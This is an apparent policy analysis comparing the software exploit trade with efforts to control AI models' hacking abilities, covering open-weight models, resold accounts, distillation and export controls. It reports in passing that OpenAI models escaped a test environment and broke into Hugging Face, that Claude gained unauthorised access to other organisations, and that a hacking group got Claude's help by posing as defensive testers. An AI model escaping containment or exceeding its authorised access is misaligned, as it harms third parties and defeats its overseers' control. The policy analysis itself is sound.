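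A licence requirement cannot prevent this, because the model and the fix are both public. Software makers can shorten the patch gap, though. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow. They suggest keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship.

### Flaws nobody has published

There is less evidence that open models can find zero-days. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, and rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium or high severity (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). Z.ai is promoting a new model, so it has an incentive to count generously, and the dispute over Anthropic's findings shows how much a total can fall once maintainers check it.

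GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that benchmark measures how well a model finds flaws that are already known. The unpublished flaw used in the Firefox attacks is a better example, and it was real enough for Mozilla to fix. However, the attacks combined it with a second flaw that came from a published patch.

Open-weight models can exploit some n-days in widely used software, but there is little evidence that they can produce complete zero-day attacks on well-defended targets.

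### Accounts sold to strangers

An attacker who wants a stronger model than any he can download may try to use someone else's account. Programs usually identify themselves to a hosted model with an API key, a kind of password that the developer uses to determine whom to bill. Anyone who steals a key, or opens accounts under false names, can sell access to people the developer never checked. Martin reported that the NCSC, in its November warning, named "illegal API resellers" and cheap open models as reasons attacks had become less expensive.

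When an AI developer sells to an account reseller, it knows who is paying but not who will use the model, as when an exploit is sold through a middleman. A nationality rule like the one in the June export order would screen the account holder but not the people using the account.

A resold account is in some ways less useful to a buyer than a copied exploit. The developer's filters still check each request, so an ordinary account gives an attacker far less help than one in a vetted tier. The developer can also close the account if it notices the traffic. Neither safeguard applies to an open-weight model on a private computer. AISI describes such a model as a "persistent and irreversible" risk once it is dangerous enough.

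The NCSC's warning, as Martin describes it, includes no figures for the size of this trade or its prices, so it is unclear whether attackers relied more on resold accounts or on open models. The difference matters for policy because developers can act against only the resellers.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also use an account to distil a model by training its own model on the answers. It needs the account only while it collects those answers. Cutting off the account afterwards doesn't stop the developer from training its model or publishing the weights.

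Evidence that particular Chinese models were made this way is mostly circumstantial. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Similar performance alone doesn't prove copying, since two companies can train similar models independently.

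A model distilled from another model's answers may be weaker than the original, especially at hacking. Safeguards make American models refuse many requests for exploits, so their answers should contain few examples for another model to learn from. This could be why the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak exploit results.

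The security blog post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* compared Opus 4.6 with GLM 5.1, a Z.ai model allegedly distilled from it. GLM 5.1 did better overall on ten scenarios built from flaws the testers had found themselves, including a flaw that let them take over accounts at a large American bank. Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models confidently, but if the allegation is true, a distilled model's abilities are not limited to those of the original.

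Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios. Blocking distillation might slow a competitor, but it would not stop that kind of training.

### What attackers did in the autumn

The attacks that the NCSC described in November depended heavily on ready-made agentic frameworks, software that directs a model through the stages of an attack and was originally meant for authorised testing. The agency named six frameworks and described Artex as the most prominent. Artex was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed hackers were using it.

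The frameworks search more exhaustively than people, work faster and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are fairly easy to detect, although the NCSC expects later versions might be stealthier. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Google's data also suggest that attackers are making more use of known flaws. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig 2026, *Google*). Over those eight months Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace the year's total would be about 210, an increase of roughly two thirds. (VulnCheck counts many more exploited flaws than Google, so their totals are not comparable.) Google attributed the rise to faster use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", and thinks attackers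 may find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to search for new flaws.

In mid-November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. The post also promotes Google's AI defence product, so the NCSC's account is better evidence.

Fears about open models were arguably premature. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Lambert considers this a weakness in the argument for banning open models. But investigators would often struggle to identify the model, because an attacker who runs it privately leaves no records with a developer. In its warning seven weeks later, the NCSC blamed cheap open models in general, which weakens Lambert's point but doesn't show that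 GLM-5.3 was responsible.

### The half-day

A broker risks having someone else's model find a flaw that the broker still has for sale. Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a New York security firm, calls such a flaw a "half-day". In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) defines it as a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, but in software that the leading AI models examine so heavily that a buyer should expect the flaw to be short-lived.

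The label depends on both where the flaw is and who knows about it. Two equally secret flaws could have very different prospects if one is in a popular browser and the other is in a factory controller that few people have tested with AI.

d'Antoine identifies several risks for buyers and sellers. A customer may think its own models can supply everything it needs. A rival may already have the same exploit. And a researcher who uses a hosted model to find a flaw may reveal it to the company that runs the model, so that the secret is no longer shared only by seller and buyer. She still thinks half-days have value and expects the market to swing between too many and too few. Her firm works in this industry, so she has some interest in defending the product.

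Shorter exploit lifespans could also change how governments use them. An agency that expects an exploit to last seven years has a good reason to attack few people, because each attack risks exposing the exploit. If it will probably stop working within months anyway, the agency gains much less by holding back and might use it more widely.

### If exploits are lost five times as fast

The earlier formula, *v* / (*r* + *h*), gives a sense of how much a half-day might be worth. With RAND's average yearly risk of loss, 0.145, and a discount rate of 10%, an exploit is worth about 4.1 years of access. Suppose that AI makes the risk five times as high, or 0.725. **The fivefold figure is an assumption, not a measurement.** The value becomes

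*v* / (0.10 + 0.725) ≈ 1.2*v*,

a fall of about 70%. The average life drops from 6.9 years to about 1.4, the same as RAND found for exploits that came from outside parties. About half of all exploits would be lost within a year, compared with 13.5% before.

Buyers would also have a stronger reason to pay in instalments, because the chance of losing an exploit within two months of a sale would rise from 2.4% to about 11%.

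A fivefold increase in RAND's total risk looks high as an average for all software. Rediscovery accounted for about 0.058 of the 0.145 total, so if AI sped up only rediscovery, its rate would have to rise about elevenfold to make the total five times as high. Rediscovery also ends an exploit only after somebody reports the flaw, the vendor fixes it and the target installs the fix, and maintainers already have thousands of reports waiting. Fivefold could still be too low for software like Firefox, where models search constantly for flaws and updates arrive every week.

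### Why some prices could rise

AI may well make the best exploits more expensive. If defenders use models to find and fix the easier flaws, fewer ways into a phone or browser will remain. Governments will still want access, so they may bid more for each. A flaw that the best models have missed may also be less likely to be found and fixed than an average flaw was before.

The same formula can express both arguments. The doubled value of access in two of these rows is only an assumption, as is the fivefold risk.

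| Assumption | Yearly risk of loss | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's average | 0.145 | 4.1*v* |
| Rediscovery alone becomes three times as fast | 0.26 | 2.8*v* |
| Total risk rises fivefold | 0.725 | 1.2*v* |
| Total risk rises fivefold, access is worth twice as much | 0.725 | 2.4*v* |
| Models keep missing the flaw, access is worth twice as much | 0.145 | 8.2*v* |

Access would have to become about 3.4 times as valuable to offset a fivefold risk. If models keep missing a flaw, any increase in the value of access raises the price directly.

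It is hard to know which flaws those are. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy network, but OpenAI's next models did within months. A buyer who pays extra for a flaw because today's models miss it is betting that future models will miss it too.

Both arguments could be right about different products. Prices would then fall for flaws that models can exploit in heavily searched software, and rise for exploit chains that models still can't build. Public price lists are a poor test because a higher offer might reflect scarcity or just advertising. Better evidence would be signed-contract prices and the number of sales for the same kind of exploit before and after Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Rising prices and falling sales would support the scarcity argument, while falling prices with steady or rising sales would suggest that models had made exploits easier to produce.

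Contract terms would help distinguish a shorter expected life for exploits from a change in demand. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive exploit as for a non-exclusive one, and that premium should shrink if buyers expect others to find the flaw anyway. Those buyers would probably also ask for longer instalment periods and more promises of free replacements. The Trenchant case produced the best recent record of actual prices, but Williams signed his last known contract in June 2025, ten months too early to show the effect of Mythos.

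## Which lessons carry over from exploits to AI models

The exploit trade is a useful guide to AI policy only where the same causes apply. The table lists the trade's main cases alongside the first attempts to control AI models.

| Case | What the control covered | Who held it | Who bought it | What changed | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption rules, 1990s | Strong encryption products | American software firms | Customers worldwide | Foreign suppliers filled the gap | Weaker protection abroad |
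| Wassenaar entry, 2013 | Spyware control systems, exploit know-how | Vendors and researchers | Mostly governments | Some licences refused or revoked | High under the 2015 US draft, low after the 2017 exemptions |
| NSO blacklisting and lawsuit | One firm's supplies and its use of WhatsApp | NSO | Police and spy agencies | Owners, finances, perhaps customers | Low, apart from revealing evidence in court |
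| Intellexa sanctions | Money, staff and dealings of one group | Intellexa | Governments | Months of disruption | Low |
| Trenchant prosecution and sanctions | Stolen exploits | An approved contractor | Operation Zero | Penalties, after the exploits had leaked | Low |
| Pall Mall texts | Conduct of states and firms | Vendors and brokers | Governments | Little that anyone can measure | Low |
| June 2026 export order | Two Anthropic models | Anthropic | Businesses, agencies, the public | 18 days of lost access, a stricter filter | High while it lasted |
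| Glasswing and OpenAI's tiers | The strongest hacking abilities | Anthropic and OpenAI | Vetted defenders | Far more flaws found and published | Long waits for outsiders, a backlog for maintainers |
| GLM-5.3's partner-only launch | Access to the model | Z.ai, then anyone | Nobody has to buy it | A few weeks' delay | Low |

How much a control burdened defenders depended less on its severity than on how it defined its targets. Even severe sanctions on named companies barely affected defenders. The encryption rules, the 2015 draft and the June order each described a type of product or user, and they covered many people who were protecting systems.

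Five lessons seem to follow from the older trade. Each rests on premises that may not hold for AI models.

### Governments that buy a capability restrain it weakly

This argument assumes that governments want the capability for themselves and that restraining the trade would leave them with less of it. Both were true of exploits. An agency that buys a zero-day loses it once the software's maker fixes the flaw, and limits on spyware vendors also limit what the police can buy.

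Governments want AI models too. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. In late April, CISA, which defends civilian government networks, still had no access to the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was later using it for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force, wanted to be able to use the strongest models from any country, including China.

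It is less clear that restraint would make a government lose its own access. A model works just as well for the NSA when foreigners can't use it, and the June order restricted only foreigners. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government limited its own access later that month. This is the best evidence against the lesson, but the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so the limits may have had little to do with hacking. By August, the NSA wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

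The lesson therefore carries over in a different form. Governments may tightly restrict other people's use of AI models, but not their own. They would also still have a reason to keep secret any software flaws their agencies find using a model.

### Sellers move to permissive countries

Spyware vendors could move because they needed little more than staff, code and a registered office. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers when export controls got in the way (Atlantic Council, *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, 2026). Moving also requires a more lenient jurisdiction. Even Israel, which generally follows the Wassenaar list, controls intrusion software less strictly than the 2013 text does (Korzak, *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, 2025).

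A leading AI developer can't move so easily. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the standard unit for training the largest models, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster also needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for these models.

Customers, though, can use foreign subsidiaries to get around rules, as sellers did in the spyware trade. The Atlantic Council article cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal because that list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing.

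Customers can also switch to a foreign model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, present the release as a response to the order, but only its timing and marketing can have been, because nobody trains such a model in a day. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the order, and price probably explains much of it, but it shows that customers had alternatives.

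### Broad definitions hit defenders first

Defenders need many of the same techniques as attackers and are more likely to obey the rules. Both points are at least as true of AI models as of exploits, because programmers, translators and security teams all use the same models.

The June order is one example, although Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate its reach when they argue that it locked most engineers at the leading American laboratories out of their own models. They rely on a figure of up to 70% for foreign-born technical staff, which includes citizens and permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

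A developer's own rules can have the same effect. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the requests. According to Aspen Digital (2026), a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they ran on their own computers.

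The developer of a hosted model can set different limits for different users, which an export list does not allow. OpenAI's newest attempt at this is GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and patch flaws and released in November with stricter safeguards against misuse (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

A definition can also cover the wrong systems. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that offensive ability comes from the model and its harness together, the harness being the software that gives the model tools and directs its work. They cite research in which the same model completed between 20% and 80% of a set of computing tasks, depending on the harness. A rule that covers only models above some score could therefore restrict a powerful model doing harmless work and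 leave a weaker one in a very good harness unrestricted. Riegler and colleagues still think access limits are necessary, but not sufficient.

### Capability leaks from approved holders

Williams could sell Trenchant's exploits because his job gave him access to them and a copy worked without the company's help. An AI developer's staff also need access to model weights, and a copy of the weights runs without the developer's help. So this lesson applies almost unchanged to weights, although none of the 2026 cases above involved stolen weights.

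A customer of a hosted model never receives the weights, so the second condition fails. The model's output leaks instead, such as an exploit it has written or the answers that a competitor uses for distillation. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to distil Claude. If the accusation is right, each account averaged only about 1,160 exchanges, which a busy programmer might well exceed. A limit on each account would have to be very low to stop this, so the developer has to recognise that the accounts belong together.

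AI has also added a kind of leak that exploit companies never faced. An exploit stays on a drive until somebody copies or uses it, but OpenAI's models left their test environment without anyone deciding to release them and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to other organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that the OpenAI models had "gone rogue", because people had turned off safeguards and failed to isolate the test. That is a fair point about blame, and it also means that an honest, approved holder can cause a leak through carelessness alone.

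### Voluntary codes attract those who already comply

Those who already follow a voluntary code have to change the least to join it. Others have little reason to join if staying out has few consequences. The Pall Mall Process fits this pattern fairly well, since the countries that support it tend to have stronger oversight of surveillance than those that don't.

American AI developers have more reason than spyware vendors to join a voluntary framework. There are only a few of them, and they want government contracts. The Commerce Department has also reminded them that it has other tools, so joining is not entirely voluntary. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without an AI law, Washington can regulate these companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions", such as export controls.

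It is hard to tell whether the threat has brought any new companies into the government's voluntary testing programme. The NSA has a key role in the programme, but its deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta reports. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed binding tests before release, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. A company that already tests its models would lose little from such a rule, which would also bind its less careful American competitors.

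The lesson applies most clearly to Chinese developers, who have little reason to join an American scheme. China's own binding rules require a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and companies had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. But those rules did not keep Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3's weights.

### What changes when the weights are public

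Models differ from exploits in five ways that matter for control, and some of those differences last only while the developer hosts the model.

| Difference from an exploit | While the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Few organisations can make one | Governments have a handful of companies to deal with | No longer matters to people content with the published model |
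| Making one takes scarce chips | Chip controls can slow competitors | Chips limit only how much people can run it |
| The developer can record and stop its use | Yes, though imperfectly | No |
| Most of its uses are lawful | A ban harms many people | The same |
| It can help repair what it finds | For customers the developer admits | For anyone who can run it |

Even for hosted models, scarcity protects only the newest ones. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months as methods improve. After two years, matching today's best model would take about an eighth of the computing power, even without better chips.

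Access to chips still matters after a model is published. IAPS cites AISI tests in which models performed up to 59% better when they could process ten times as much text. A government with a large data centre could therefore get more from GLM-5.3 than a criminal with one server, although one success might be enough for the criminal.

Records are useful, but they often reveal misuse only after some harm has been done. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations by pretending to do defensive testing, and had broken into a few of them before Anthropic intervened.

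The most important remaining difference between exploits and AI models is that models can help with repairs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which uses "bugonomics" to mean the economics of software flaws, argues that buyers of expensive exploits are paying for exclusive, working access. An exploit loses its value when the flaw is fixed, whereas defenders can keep using a model to find flaws, prove that they are real and draft patches.

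Publishing a model removes most of the features that make it easier to control than an exploit, but keeps those that make a ban burdensome. It can also take the model outside export controls, which generally exempt software in the public domain, according to SIPRI.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that, because safeguards cannot stop attackers who have open weights, researchers should train offensive agents, confine them to audited test networks and use the findings to train agents that only defend. It is uncertain how cleanly offensive and defensive agents can be separated, since recognising a flaw well enough to fix it takes much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

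### When a delay is worth its cost

Critics object that all such controls have failed for thirty years. Peter Girnus made a version of this argument when he criticised the June order, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the 1990s encryption rules failed.

The objection is largely right if the aim was to deny a technology permanently. But a control that only delays access can still be worthwhile, because it gives defenders time to repair systems before attackers catch up. Nobody has good data on how much delay the older controls caused.

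The case for delay can be written as a simple test. Suppose a control lasts *L* months. Let *a* be the harm from attacks that it prevents each month, and *c* the monthly harm to defenders who lose access. Let *R* be the later harm that people avoid because defenders used the time for repairs they would not otherwise have made, and *K* any lasting cost, such as lost trust. The delay is worth its cost if

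(*a* − *c*)*L* + *R* > *K*.

**Attackers must lack a good substitute.** Otherwise *a* is close to zero, as it was for the results in Amazon's report on Fable 5. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks would give a jailbreak a score of zero when a public tool can do the same thing.

The control's value also depends on which attackers it holds back. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks the leading cyber powers have probably had abilities like those of Mythos for years, at higher cost. He expects the main beneficiaries to be less advanced criminals and countries without specialised hacking units. CEPA also reports that China says it has two or three programmes that find flaws about as well as Mythos. Neither claim is easy to check. If Lewis is right, a delay does the most against criminals and the least against Chinese and Russian intelligence,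 the threat that Lutnick used to justify the June order.

**Defenders must keep access.** Their access keeps *c* low and makes *R* possible. The June order shut out defenders along with attackers, so defenders had no time to use the models for repairs. On the public evidence, the order fails the test unless the jailbreak was much more dangerous than Amazon's examples. Vetted access does better because it lets defenders use the model while keeping most attackers out.

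**Repairs must reach users before the delay ends.** Defenders had about five months between the launch of Mythos Preview and early September, when anyone could download the nearly comparable GLM-5.3. By then, open-source projects had patched only 18% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Users then have to install each patch. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 to 43 days. At that pace, half of the affected systems would be safe by early September only if the patch came out by late July. Flaws that nobody is known to exploit probably take longer to fix, because they seem less urgent.

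Despite these figures, the five-month delay had some value. Large companies fixed flaws in their own products, and many of the reported open-source flaws may never attract an attacker. But for open-source software, most of the possible benefit depended on repairs that had not been made when the delay ended. Faster repairs would have helped more than a longer delay, and their benefits would have lasted after it ended.

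The lasting cost *K* is the hardest term to estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States once degraded the civilian signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. A short interruption of access to an AI model could similarly persuade allies to spend heavily on substitutes, after which the next American control would gain less time.

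### Which option answers which lesson

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single control, and recommends layering several. The main options for controlling AI models address different lessons from the exploit market.

| Option | Lesson it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Buyers move between countries; approved accounts leak | Open-weight models |
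| Control of weights and chips | Capability leaks from approved holders | Weights already published |
| Government purchasing rules | Governments restrain what they buy weakly | Sellers that don't want government business |
| Liability | Voluntary codes attract the compliant | Developers and attackers beyond a court's reach |
| Paying for repair | Broad rules hit defenders first | Patches that users don't install |

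**Customer checks** would work best if they covered owners as well as account holders. The Atlantic Council article recommends that every AI reseller and business customer in the chain disclose its owners. It also recommends closer attention to people who move between restricted companies and new ones. These measures could expose a restricted company's Singapore subsidiary, but they would do little about thousands of accounts in false names unless developers also verified individuals. Strict checks could also keep out small security teams that have trouble proving who they are.

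**Controls on weights and chips** fit export law better than controls on prompts do. IAPS supports keeping chip controls because computing power helps an adversary both train and use models. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip restrictions. The gap did narrow, but it might have narrowed faster without the restrictions, so its size alone can't settle whether they worked.

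In July, members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". According to Aspen Digital, it would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. This would make an emergency order like the one in June easier to carry out and give it a firmer legal basis, but it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

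**Purchasing rules** are the most direct response to weak restraint by governments, because they bind the buyer. The 2023 order on spyware is a possible model. Cyber Command's AI chief told Axios that existing military rules cover the risk of hitting hospitals and schools, and that the command would never use a tool without human involvement. Those rules concern attacks, but a purchasing rule could also set out what an agency must do with the flaws a model finds, and whether it must tell the vendor. Such rules are becoming more necessary as more official users get access to these models. In November, OpenAI gave NATO its most advanced cyber model, and NATO staff built AI agents with the company's help during an exercise (Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

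**Liability** would give careless companies a reason to take more care even if they never sign a voluntary code. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law a directive that treats AI systems as products and makes developers strictly liable for defects, so victims need not prove negligence. The United States has no comparable federal law. It is uncertain whether a court would call a model defective because a criminal used it to break into a third party's network.

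Liability also has to fall on the right company. Riegler and colleagues would place the duty to assess a system on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. Often that is the company that builds the harness. They point out that the EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers, none of which clearly describes such a company. A harness builder that publishes its code for free and has no money would still be a poor target for a lawsuit.

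**Paying for repair** doesn't prevent leaks, but it reduces the damage they do. IAPS suggests government bounties for critical open-source software, modelled on a German programme that pays maintainers for fixing flaws as well as researchers for finding them. Aspen Digital adds that giving defenders models without people to check the results produces "noise without signal". By May, several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

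Project Glasswing's launch funding was mostly credits for using the model, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Some of the credits could help with patches, but volunteers can't use them to pay for the time it takes to review a patch. Public money for that time would be useful under every other option in the table, and would remain useful after the next model's weights became public.
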